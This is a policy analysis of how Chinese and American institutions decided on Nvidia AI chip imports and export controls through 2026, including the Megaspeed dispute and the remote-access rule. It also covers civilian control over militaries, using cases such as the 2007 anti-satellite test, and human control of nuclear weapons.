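Officials were discouraging Nvidia purchases before the dispute began. The Taipei Times (2024) reported in September that MIIT and other regulators had used "window guidance" (instructions without the force of law) to steer companies towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Companies had reasons to resist. TechRadar reported that Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance thought Nvidia's hardware performed better, and DeepSeek delayed a model after trouble training it on Huawei's chips.

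The American government banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to keep China "addicted" to American technology, according to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20. The CAC pointed to a bill in the American Congress that would require exported AI chips to carry location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

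Alongside the summons, the CAC less publicly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop ordering the H20 on security grounds, and coordinated with the NDRC and MIIT, according to a Financial Times report that Notebookcheck summarised. The report's sources said Lutnick's remark had insulted senior officials. The remark may have sped up the CAC's action, but it cannot explain guidance that MIIT was giving a year earlier. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) found the warnings strongest for government and national security work. In September the CAC told companies to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November the government reportedly banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, according to Global Trade Alert (2025).

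In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The NDRC and MIIT called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent on 10 December and asked how many H200s they needed, according to Tom's Hardware's *China holds 'emergency meetings' to discuss Nvidia H200 purchases*. Officials considered barring the chip from sensitive sectors such as finance and energy, and tying each company's purchases to the number of Chinese chips it bought.

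Chinese companies ordered more than two million Nvidia H200 chips, while customs officers told shipping agents that the chips could not enter. In late January 2026, officials approved more than 400,000 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). DeepSeek received approval soon after. Reuters' *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips* gives the best available account of each ministry's role. MIIT and the commerce ministry granted the approvals, while the NDRC was still deciding the conditions, though only one source described the NDRC's part. Another source said the licences were so restrictive that customers were not turning them into orders, according to The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*.

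Little happened for months. In early July, Chinese officials were planning to let selected companies buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips, but the companies would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not do, according to Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026). On 14 July an American official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips. The US government had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Chinese officials wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* reports that the NDRC oversees each order.

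The companies' aims are the clearest, because they placed orders. The CAC stated its security concern publicly, but the public record doesn't show whether it was sincere. The concern fits the especially strong warnings about government work, but it doesn't explain why officials later allowed in a more powerful chip from the same supplier. The goal of self-reliance explains more. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, inferred in August 2025 that officials were using uncertainty over the rules to guarantee Huawei enough customers for all the chips it could make. They still allowed some H20 purchases to meet demand, which he took to mean that Chinese alternatives remained inadequate. His comments appeared in a Bloomberg report that Advisor Perspectives (2025) republished.

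Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another American policy institute, told the Washington Post in November 2026 that the "more influential parts of Beijing" wanted to build up the domestic chip industry and eventually stop using Nvidia's chips. *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026) quotes him as doubting that the new American rule would provoke much reaction. The two ministries responded with statements on 17 November, but neither announced a specific measure, so the statements hardly count against his view.

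The small number of chips that entered the mainland fits Chan's reading, but it fits equally well with a single decision-maker who wants companies to be able to train models and Huawei to keep its customers at home. Such a leader would refuse the H20 because Huawei could match it, and admit only a few of the more capable H200s. Companies could still train models on the other H200s abroad. This would also explain the ministries' protest, since the American rule threatened the use of chips outside China.

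An analyst forecasting imports into the mainland can probably treat China as a single actor, because no company can legally get around customs officers. That model is not good enough for forecasting how much computing power Chinese companies will have, because they can rent chips abroad and have their own reasons to do so.

### What outsiders cannot observe

The Politburo and the party commissions do not publish minutes of their debates, so an outsider can rarely tell whether Xi decided something, approved what others had agreed or never considered it. Window guidance often leaves no public text. Sheehan says turf wars are "really hard to understand from the outside". He adds that some reporting lines exist only on paper, while others give real control and appear on no official chart.

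People also know less than the number of news reports suggests. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* and Notebookcheck repeat the same Financial Times story about Lutnick's remark, so they are one piece of evidence. Most of the sources are anonymous. Someone at a company may know exactly what an official told the company to do without knowing who argued for the instruction or why.

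An analyst can be very confident that Chinese officials held back H200 imports, because American testimony and reports from the Chinese side agree. An analyst can also be fairly confident that the NDRC was central to this effort, since separate reports from December, January and August all describe it that way. There is little basis for confidence about what individual ministers wanted or whether Xi ruled on the matter himself. Chan's reading is therefore more useful as a forecast that imports will stay limited than as an account of which officials prevailed.

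## Who decides on AI in the White House, the agencies and Congress

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published in its own name the American chip rule that two Chinese ministries condemned in November 2026. But in an unusual disclaimer, its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, told the Washington Post that the wording suggested Commerce had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line", as Waldvogel and colleagues report.

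In Washington too, the body that announces a decision may not have made it. American officials leak, testify and give interviews far more than Chinese officials do, so outsiders have more evidence, but much of it comes from people with an interest in the outcome.

### The president and the departments

The president can settle most disputes over AI inside the executive branch, and export-control law lets him tighten or loosen controls on chip sales without asking Congress. His position can change quickly. In May 2026 Donald Trump dropped a planned executive order on AI after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, relayed the industry's concerns. The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn* describes three warring factions. In June Trump signed an order on testing frontier models.

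The National Security Council (NSC) coordinates the departments and prepares decisions for the president. Marco Rubio is both national security adviser and secretary of state, so the president can get one opinion from two posts that might otherwise disagree. The State Department's arms control bureau would be a natural choice to lead AI talks about military stability, though it did not lead the last round, in Geneva in 2024.

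The Treasury had little to do with AI until Trump put its secretary, Scott Bessent, in charge of trade negotiations with China. The planned AI talks between the two governments grew out of those negotiations. Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to be stretched.

The Commerce Department has the most direct powers over AI. Its Bureau of Industry and Security licenses chip exports. In January 2026 the bureau published a rule allowing case-by-case review of applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which it had previously presumed it would refuse, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Commerce also leads the committee that runs the Entity List, a list of companies that suppliers need a licence to sell to. The department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing centre.

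### Testing and releasing models

CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their models, but the agreements are voluntary and CAISI cannot block a release. It has little protection from the White House, which pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, in April 2026, four days into the job, because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented the new executive order. A Chinese analyst could conclude from this that Washington was hiding a breakthrough, even though a dispute over who runs the testing would explain it just as well.

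The June order directs the national security agencies and CAISI to write a secret test of models' hacking abilities. It encourages, but does not require, developers to hand over their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy from the White House, helped draft the order and wanted to lead the work. The Energy Department has more experience testing models. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

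None of these bodies licenses models. Commerce came closest in mid-2026, when it used export law to bar "foreign nationals" from Anthropic's Fable 5 model because it feared adversaries could get around the model's safeguards. Otherwise, American companies decide when to release their models. A release is therefore good evidence of what the company wanted, but all it shows about the government is that no official stopped it.

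The states have gone further than the federal government in imposing legal requirements on AI companies. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In July 2026 Illinois adopted the first state law requiring large developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. An analyst who wants to know what American companies must disclose in 2027 should read these laws before any White House statement.

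| Body | Main power over AI | A dated act | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Issues executive orders and settles disputes between departments | June 2026: signed an order on testing frontier models | Asia Society |
| National Security Council | Coordinates the departments | November 2026: wrote the chip rule with the Treasury | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Treasury | Leads trade talks with China | By May 2026: ran the negotiations that led to plans for AI talks | Asia Society |
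| Commerce (export bureau) | Licenses chip exports and leads the blacklist committee | January 2026: opened H200 sales to case-by-case review | PBS News |
| State | Conducts diplomacy and sits on the blacklist committee | May 2024: led the Geneva AI talks jointly with the NSC | Asia Society |
| CAISI | Tests models by agreement with developers | June 2026: reportedly received orders to stop publishing results | Asia Society |
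| Energy | Runs classified tests for nuclear risks | April 2024: began testing Anthropic's models | Asia Society |
| Congress | Passes laws, investigates and approves treaties | November 2026: a House committee published figures on chip approvals | PBS News |
| States | Pass binding rules for developers | July 2026: Illinois required independent audits | Morrison Foerster |

### The chip dispute as Beijing could follow it

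On 10 November 2026, an official in Beijing who relied on the published rules would have seen a lenient American government. For *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, Curi and Caputo (2026) checked the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, and found that the Commerce Department had added no companies to the Entity List in more than a year. In early 2025 the department had promised to rescind and replace a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip exports, but it had not yet done so. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips meanwhile went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. But the record was not entirely lenient, since in June China's commerce ministry had objected to a Commerce move to close "regulatory loopholes" in the chip industry,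 according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

On 11 November the news site Axios published two accounts of a cabinet fight over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Other companies and officials had accused Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which it denied. In May, a classified memo had warned President Trump about the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed employee whom American intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, but that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, stalled each time.

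The 5 November meeting took place in the White House Situation Room, two days after the midterm elections. Bessent asked why Megaspeed was not on the blacklist, and the secretaries of state and defence and the trade representative sided with him. Lutnick said he needed to check with the president, so the group went to the Oval Office that afternoon. Trump phoned Elon Musk, who also favoured the controls. Lutnick warned that they would "start a trade war with China", but Trump told the group to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to develop some options and come back.

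This account comes from six unnamed sources who plainly side with Bessent. Some heard the discussions, and others were only briefed on them. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations. The Washington Post also reported that Trump had directed Lutnick to pursue restrictions and that Lutnick resisted, though its sources may overlap with Axios's.

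Bessent confirmed part of the story on television on 13 November, the day after Huang resigned. He said that the Treasury, State and Defense Departments and the trade representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). The months of disagreement are therefore well established, but the three presidential approvals are less certain.

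Commerce issued the rule on 16 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H200s. This requirement exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, but exempts American-owned companies.

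Trump left for Asia the same morning. Asked about the dispute, he told reporters that he understood "both sides" and said "I'll make a decision". His government had just published a decision, but he may have meant the Megaspeed listing, which was still undecided. The next day he called the disagreement "two opinions".

Both Chinese ministries said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed. The commerce ministry made its threat of countermeasures conditional on the United States "going its own way", according to Global Times. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen. On 20 November, Bessent said the proper chip restrictions were in place. The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November, according to *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell,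 2026). The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had taken place, according to *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

### Three explanations

If the government is treated as a single decision-maker, as in Allison's Model I, the obvious motive is leverage over Beijing, but that explains only part of what happened. Reuters notes that Trump often announces technology threats or restrictions before meetings with Beijing, and a new restriction followed by a hint that he was still deciding would suit a negotiator. Leverage does not explain the approvals in May and August, because a threat works only if the other side knows about it, and nobody had told Beijing about the approvals. The disclaimer in the press release is also odd, since a government bargaining as one would be unlikely to publicize that one department had written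 another's rule.

Model II is about procedures. The rule amends ten parts of the export regulations, which is a lot to draft in the eleven days after the Oval Office meeting, so someone had probably written much of it earlier. If so, the events of November explain when the rule came out but not why it was written. Entity listings follow a different procedure. The committee includes Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, and under the export regulations a majority can add a company. Bessent's allies therefore seem to have had the votes for months. Commerce could still delay because it chairs the committee and publishes its decisions, which may be what Bessent meant by "the pen".

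In Model III, the rule is the result of a bargain, and Lutnick's position in that bargain weakened in November. Huang, whom the press had described as close to Lutnick, resigned after admitting to an affair with the Megaspeed employee. Bessent's side got its rule, but Commerce will still decide the licence applications case by case. That looks like a compromise, though Commerce may have kept the job only because no other department has the staff to do it.

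The two men's jobs are a poor guide to their positions. Bessent wanted stricter export controls than the official responsible for enforcing them, even though Bessent was negotiating with China and might have been expected to avoid provoking it. Waldvogel and colleagues trace the two men's rivalry to late 2024, when both wanted to run the Treasury. The rivalry may have made the quarrel more bitter, but it does not explain why Bessent was the one who wanted stricter controls, since they could have been rivals whichever side each took.

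Axios's account looks like agent slack, with Lutnick failing to carry out orders. However, one of its sources described Lutnick meeting Trump privately to change his mind about the controls. If Trump withdrew his approval after such talks, Lutnick was following his latest instructions. Trump also took Lutnick with him to China, which Reuters read as a sign of continued support. On the public evidence, an undecided president is a better explanation than a disobedient secretary, because Trump voiced his doubts on the record and the claims of disobedience come from Lutnick's opponents. Both could be partly true, because a subordinate can delay more easily when he knows the leader is undecided.

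### Earlier reversals on chip sales

Policy on the H20 and H200 had already changed direction several times:

- April 2025: the White House dropped a plan to restrict the H20 after a dinner at Trump's Florida club, according to WBHM's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*. The government banned the chip later that month anyway.
- July 2025: it lifted the ban after Huang met Trump at the White House, as Fortune (2025) reported.
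- December 2025: Trump agreed to H200 sales in return for a 25 per cent charge.
- By 11 May 2026: Commerce had approved exports of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested.
- November 2026: the government restricted remote access to chips, and Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite its approvals.

Some of these changes probably came partly from Huang's personal access to Trump, the subject of Transformer's *Not everyone's happy about Jensen Huang's direct line to Trump*. Anyone who took the latest announcement to show lasting American intentions would have been wrong within months.

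Officials' accounts of what the president wants are not much more reliable. Bessent said on 13 November that Trump had made it "very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100, according to Associated Press' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). But Trump had publicly agreed to the sale of the H200, which is more powerful. Departments also contradict each other. Commerce approved 75,000 chips for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, although the Defense Department had identified both as having ties to the Chinese military.

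### What Beijing could infer

The long delay could have persuaded Beijing that Washington had decided to tolerate Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. A company that planned to train its next model in Malaysia on that assumption would have made an expensive mistake, because data centres already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold must now get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, to continue. The delay shows only that fear of Chinese retaliation influenced at least one cabinet member. Beijing has some reason to think that its threats were taken seriously, but not that they will work next time, because Lutnick made the argument about retaliation on 5 November and lost.

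The scandal was a strong domestic reason to issue the rule that week. Commerce faced reports that it had ignored smuggling, and the Treasury secretary had just gone on television and blamed the department. An official in Beijing who looked only at the timing could make a more dangerous error, concluding that Trump had saved up the rule to humiliate Xi days before their meeting, and recommend retaliation. The evidence does not rule out that Trump also wanted leverage, but the official could safely draw the weaker conclusion that the summit did not matter enough to the people in charge for them to hold the rule back.

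It is reasonable to infer from Trump's remarks that he had not settled how strictly to apply the rule, but not that he will withdraw it. As of 20 November he had not done so, and Bessent was saying that remote access "has been curtailed". Trump could have stopped the rule and didn't, so it would also be a mistake to see him as a friend of China overruled by hawkish advisers, the way Truman saw Stalin as the prisoner of his Politburo. The licensing decisions will show how strictly the rule is to be applied better than anything Trump tells reporters. The bureau is also taking public comments until 19 January 2027, which gives it a routine way to soften the text.

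An analyst forecasting when the next American restriction will arrive needs to look at the different parts of the government, because the Commerce Department can delay a restriction for months. But a Chinese company deciding whether to lease a data centre in Malaysia can treat the existing rule as United States policy, whoever wrote it.

### Congress

Members of Congress have generally been more willing than the White House to restrict AI trade with China. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the figures on Commerce's chip approvals. The next day, Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits, while the Republican chairs of two House committees released a report on Chinese models with downloadable weights. The report warned that American companies were adopting the models because they were cheap and worked well, and that removing them later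 would take years. The chairs wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

Other members are more worried about AI itself than about China. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It would mainly target American companies. Citing the bill as evidence that the United States wants to stop developing advanced AI, or the chairs' report as evidence that it wants to shut China out, treats the views of about two of Congress's 535 members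 as the country's, and neither document is binding.

The wording could also mislead foreign readers. Since a presidential order in September 2026, federal agencies have used "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence of any kind, and the chip rule does so throughout, according to a footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Sanders and Casar use almost the same term for far more powerful AI that does not yet exist. A translator who missed the difference could wrongly report that the White House was exporting the same technology that senators wanted to ban.

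Control of Congress changed in the midterm elections of 3 November, with effect from January 2027, and this matters first for investigations. House Democrats were already seeking records on Commerce's handling of the Megaspeed case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). A committee's majority can subpoena documents that minority members can only request, so foreign analysts may soon have better evidence about who delayed what. Legislation will be harder to pass. Casar has called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the new Congress, but it would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

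## How far leaders' AI intentions bind their militaries and security services

The ministries and departments that license chips and test models cannot give orders to the armed forces or intelligence agencies. These organisations answer to the top leader through their own chains of command and hide much of their work even from the rest of government. When a leader promises restraint in military AI, outsiders therefore need to judge whether they will comply.

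Governments have faced the same uncertainty several times over satellites, aircraft and balloons, when an operation embarrassed a country's own diplomats and outsiders suspected that its leader had not known about it. A leader who has never heard of a weapons programme has lost control of the military, but it is normal for someone running a large government not to know the date of one test.

### The anti-satellite test of 2007

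On 11 January 2007 China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite with an interceptor launched on a ballistic missile. The American government asked Beijing about it privately, got no substantive reply and went public on 18 January. The next day a foreign ministry spokesman told Reuters, "I really don't know; I've only seen the foreign reports." A defence ministry official also denied knowing about the test. The foreign ministry publicly confirmed the test on 23 January, after what Mulvenon's *Rogue Warriors?* calls 12 days of silence.

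American officials wondered whether President Hu Jintao had known about the test. Hu chaired the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, and was the only civilian whose post gave him access to testing programmes. Mulvenon considered whether Hu knew nothing, knew about the programme but not the date, or knew the date and misjudged the foreign reaction. If Hu knew nothing, he would have needed time to investigate, which would best explain his government's silence afterwards. The silence is hardest to explain if he knew the date, because his government could have prepared a statement, as China did for its first nuclear test in 1964. Mulvenon still thought it most plausible that Hu knew about the programme but not the date, and noted that American leaders often know only the outline of their own large weapons projects.

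There was also some evidence of planning. Earlier Chinese defence white papers had opposed weapons in space, but the one published in December 2006 dropped that language. *China's ASAT Test* (Saunders and Lutes, 2007) describes a meeting at the American National Defense University where experts thought Hu had almost certainly approved the programme. The foreign ministry's confusion suggested that nobody had warned it about the test. One expert suggested that secrecy rules may have put the senior people who approved anti-satellite work in one closed group and the engineers and officers who did the work in another, with few people in both. Hardly anyone would then have known enough to predict the diplomatic damage.

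*A Different View of China's ASAT Test* (Lewis, Kulacki and Hitchens 2007) reports a similar story that Gregory Kulacki and Jeffrey Lewis heard from Chinese colleagues. They were told that engineers had driven the project and tested the anti-satellite weapon when the technology was ready. Officials had probably heard that the debris would raise the risk of damage to another satellite by about 1 per cent, which would not alarm an engineer. Many Chinese thought the test had been a mistake. Kulacki and Lewis admitted that they could not tell whether the test was aimed at the United States.

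Mulvenon suggested watching whom the leadership punished, and named General Chen Bingde, head of the department that almost certainly ran the test, as a candidate. Instead, Chen became chief of the general staff that September. A leader would be unlikely to promote a general who had just hidden a weapons programme from him, so Hu probably knew at least something about it. When the PLA tested a missile interceptor in January 2010, the state news agency announced it the same day, so the leadership had apparently improved how it handled publicity while continuing to develop the weapons.

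### The J-20 and the balloon

On 11 January 2011 the PLA flew its J-20 stealth fighter for the first time, while the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, was in Beijing to mend military relations. Gates raised the flight with President Hu Jintao that afternoon. The Los Angeles Times article *Military tests China stealth fighter without telling leaders* (2011) reports an American official as saying that neither Hu nor the other civilians present had known about it. Hu then confirmed the flight and told Gates that the test was preplanned and unrelated to his visit.

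This is weak evidence that Hu didn't know about the flight, because it rests on how surprised some Chinese officials looked to some Americans. NDTV reported that photographs of the flight had been on Chinese military websites for hours, so Hu's staff had at least had the chance to tell him. He may also have been startled that Gates brought it up. RANE (2011), a risk analysis service, found Hu's supposed surprise even harder to believe than the claim that the flight's timing was a coincidence.

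Three days later Gates spoke of a worrying "disconnect" between China's military and civilian leaders. He grouped the flight with the 2007 test and a 2009 confrontation between Chinese vessels and an American surveillance ship. But he also said he had "no doubt" that Hu and the civilian leadership had ultimate authority over the military, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gates confident of China leader's control over military* (2011). Gates was distinguishing civilian leaders' control of the military from their communication with it, and many later accounts of a rogue Chinese army confuse the two.

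In late January 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted over Alaska and then the American mainland. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing, and the Air Force shot the balloon down off the East Coast on 4 February. In June President Biden told donors that Xi Jinping had been upset because "he didn't know it was there". He added that the wind had blown the balloon off course, according to Axios' *Biden refers to China's Xi as a dictator* (2023). An official briefed on the intelligence told reporters that Biden's remarks matched the government's private assessment (The Irish Times, 2023). That assessment is better evidence than people's expressions in a meeting, although outsiders cannot examine it.

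China's foreign ministry called the remarks absurd and repeated that the balloon was for weather research, according to Fortune (2023). The denial is weak evidence of what Xi knew, because accepting Biden's excuse would have meant admitting both that the balloon was spying and that China's president was ill-informed. Other analysts thought Xi probably knew about the balloon programme, which was run by a military space and intelligence force, according to The Washington Times (2023). Biden and these analysts could both be right, since Xi could have known about the programme without knowing that one of its balloons was over Montana.

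### Control without close supervision

*Civil-Military "Rules of the Game"* (Scobell 2017) describes an unwritten bargain in which the army obeys the party and the party lets the army run its own affairs. Civilian leaders decide when to go to war, and officers manage the war. Only the Central Military Commission gives the army orders, and in 2017 it had ten military members and one civilian. After the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, Premier Wen Jiabao tried to house the government's and the army's relief headquarters together. A general reportedly resisted because Wen was outside his chain of command. A promise about military AI from a Chinese premier or foreign minister would likewise do little to bind the army until the commission turned it into an order.

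*PLA Influence on China's National Security Policymaking*, edited by Saunders and Scobell, also finds that civilian party leaders remain in control, with the PLA gaining influence on purely military questions and losing it on political ones. Michael Swaine's chapter raises doubts about the oversight of weapons tests and operations abroad, because China lacked an effective equivalent of the American National Security Council. Taylor Fravel's chapter warns against taking those doubts too far. He argues that the PLA's actions in disputed waters reflected a consensus among top leaders, so blaming each clash at sea on local commanders would wrongly treat the PLA and the leadership as divided.

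Xi has chaired a national security commission since 2013, when it was created partly to coordinate these organisations better. If Biden was right that Xi did not know about the balloon, the commission had not fully solved the coordination problem ten years later.

### The American U-2 flight of 1960

On 1 May 1960, two weeks before Dwight Eisenhower was due to meet Nikita Khrushchev at a summit in Paris, Soviet air defences shot down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside the Soviet Union. The US government said it was a weather research plane that had strayed off course. Khrushchev then revealed that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was alive and in Soviet custody. On 7 May the State Department conceded that a spy flight had probably taken place but denied that anyone in Washington had authorised it. Khrushchev said he was willing to believe that Eisenhower had known nothing about it.

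Eisenhower had approved the overflights himself, and his staff had set 1 May as the last permitted day for this flight. He took responsibility on 11 May, and the summit collapsed the following week. He wanted the summit to succeed, but he also wanted photographs of Soviet missile sites and accepted the risk. A Soviet analyst who reasoned that no president would sabotage his own diplomacy would have blamed the CIA for Eisenhower's decision. For the same reason, the bad timing of the J-20 test flight is weak evidence that Hu didn't know about it.

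American presidents may also not know what their forces are doing. On 27 October 1962, the day a U-2 was shot down over Cuba, another U-2 got lost while collecting air samples near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Kennedy had not ordered it there. Khrushchev complained the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

Leaders in all these cases probably knew about the programme, but how much they knew about the particular operation varied. A leader's promise on AI should therefore be a better guide to the systems a military builds and its standing rules than to what one unit does in a particular operation.

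### Who controls military AI

Chinese military writers have been more cautious about AI than the PLA's slogan of "intelligentised" warfare suggests. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles in which defence experts complained of poor data, weak networks and inadequate testing, and worried about whether AI systems were trustworthy. Some of these experts may have stressed the problems to win funding, but officers who distrust a system have their own reason to keep people in charge of it.

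The PLA's command structure gives Chinese leaders reasons both for and against autonomous weapons, and an analyst can't tell from the structure alone which will prevail. Commanders share authority with political commissars, and party committees take the major decisions, so a weapon that chose its own targets would bypass the people who enforce party control. However, official military media have complained for about a decade of the "five incapables", commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. A leader who believes this about his officers might prefer a machine that does what it was programmed to do.

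Xi has also removed many senior officers. In 2023 he replaced the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. In 2024 the party expelled two former defence ministers, and in October 2025 it expelled nine senior officers, including a vice-chair of the Central Military Commission. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the commission's senior vice-chair, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its joint staff. That left only Xi and one general of the seven members appointed to the commission in 2022.

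These removals are hard to reconcile with Scobell's 2017 claim that the top leader in practice always accepted his generals' recommendations on defence. They are strong evidence that Xi can dismiss anyone in uniform, but weaker evidence that officers carry out his orders, because he had promoted many of the same people and their alleged misconduct often went back years. The military newspaper accused Zhang and Liu of undermining Xi's authority over the commission, but it is the leadership's own paper and the accusation justifies what the leadership had just done. Officers who have watched colleagues disappear may obey faster, but they may also hide an AI system's failure for longer, leaving Xi less able to tell whether his own promises are being kept.

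The same caution applies to the United States. President Trump's dismissal of General Charles Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in February 2025 showed the president's power over appointments but very little about how a drone unit follows its rules.

The Pentagon is now trying to put its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*. The two officials setting it up, Owen West and Max Strasiser, report directly to Hegseth. In a memo of 30 November they gave these target dates, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

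- 4 December 2026: send implementation guidance to the forces
- 31 December 2026: consult Congress on the command's powers
- 7 January 2027: nominate a commander
- 1 October 2027: begin operating

A new combatant command needs authorisation in law. West and Strasiser wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress did not pass legislation.

The command could make an American promise easier to carry out, because one four-star commander could apply a rule on human involvement that several services might otherwise interpret differently. But it would also be a large organisation whose budget and prestige depend on autonomous weapons, which would give its commander reasons to read any such rule narrowly. The mission that West and Strasiser describe stresses speed, scale and low cost and does not mention human control. A Chinese analyst could infer little from this omission, because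 mission statements seldom contain rules on the use of force and many unmanned weapons have a human operator.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi affirmed at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. It was a political statement that neither country's legislature had to approve.

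Few people would have to carry out a promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike, and the officers of Strategic Command would transmit the order. In China, the order would come from the Central Military Commission under Xi and go to the Rocket Force and the other nuclear units. Keeping the promise also requires little of either leader, because a leader who handed this decision to a machine would be giving up the greatest power of the office. The promise is therefore believable, but it is a poor test of whether either leader would accept a restraint that went against their interests.

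The joint statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. Suppose an AI system that reads radar and satellite data reports an incoming attack, and the president has ten minutes to respond. The president still decides, but almost everything he or she knows about the attack comes from the system. The Defense Department's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* had already gone further on this point, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision.

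Outsiders can check very little about whether China and the United States are honoring their commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. Neither country's inspectors examine the other's nuclear command software, and satellite images cannot show whether a human is in charge of a system. Published American doctrine helps somewhat. China publishes much less, so confidence that it will honor the commitment depends mostly on Xi's evident interest in keeping the decision for himself.

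### The Shenzhen understanding

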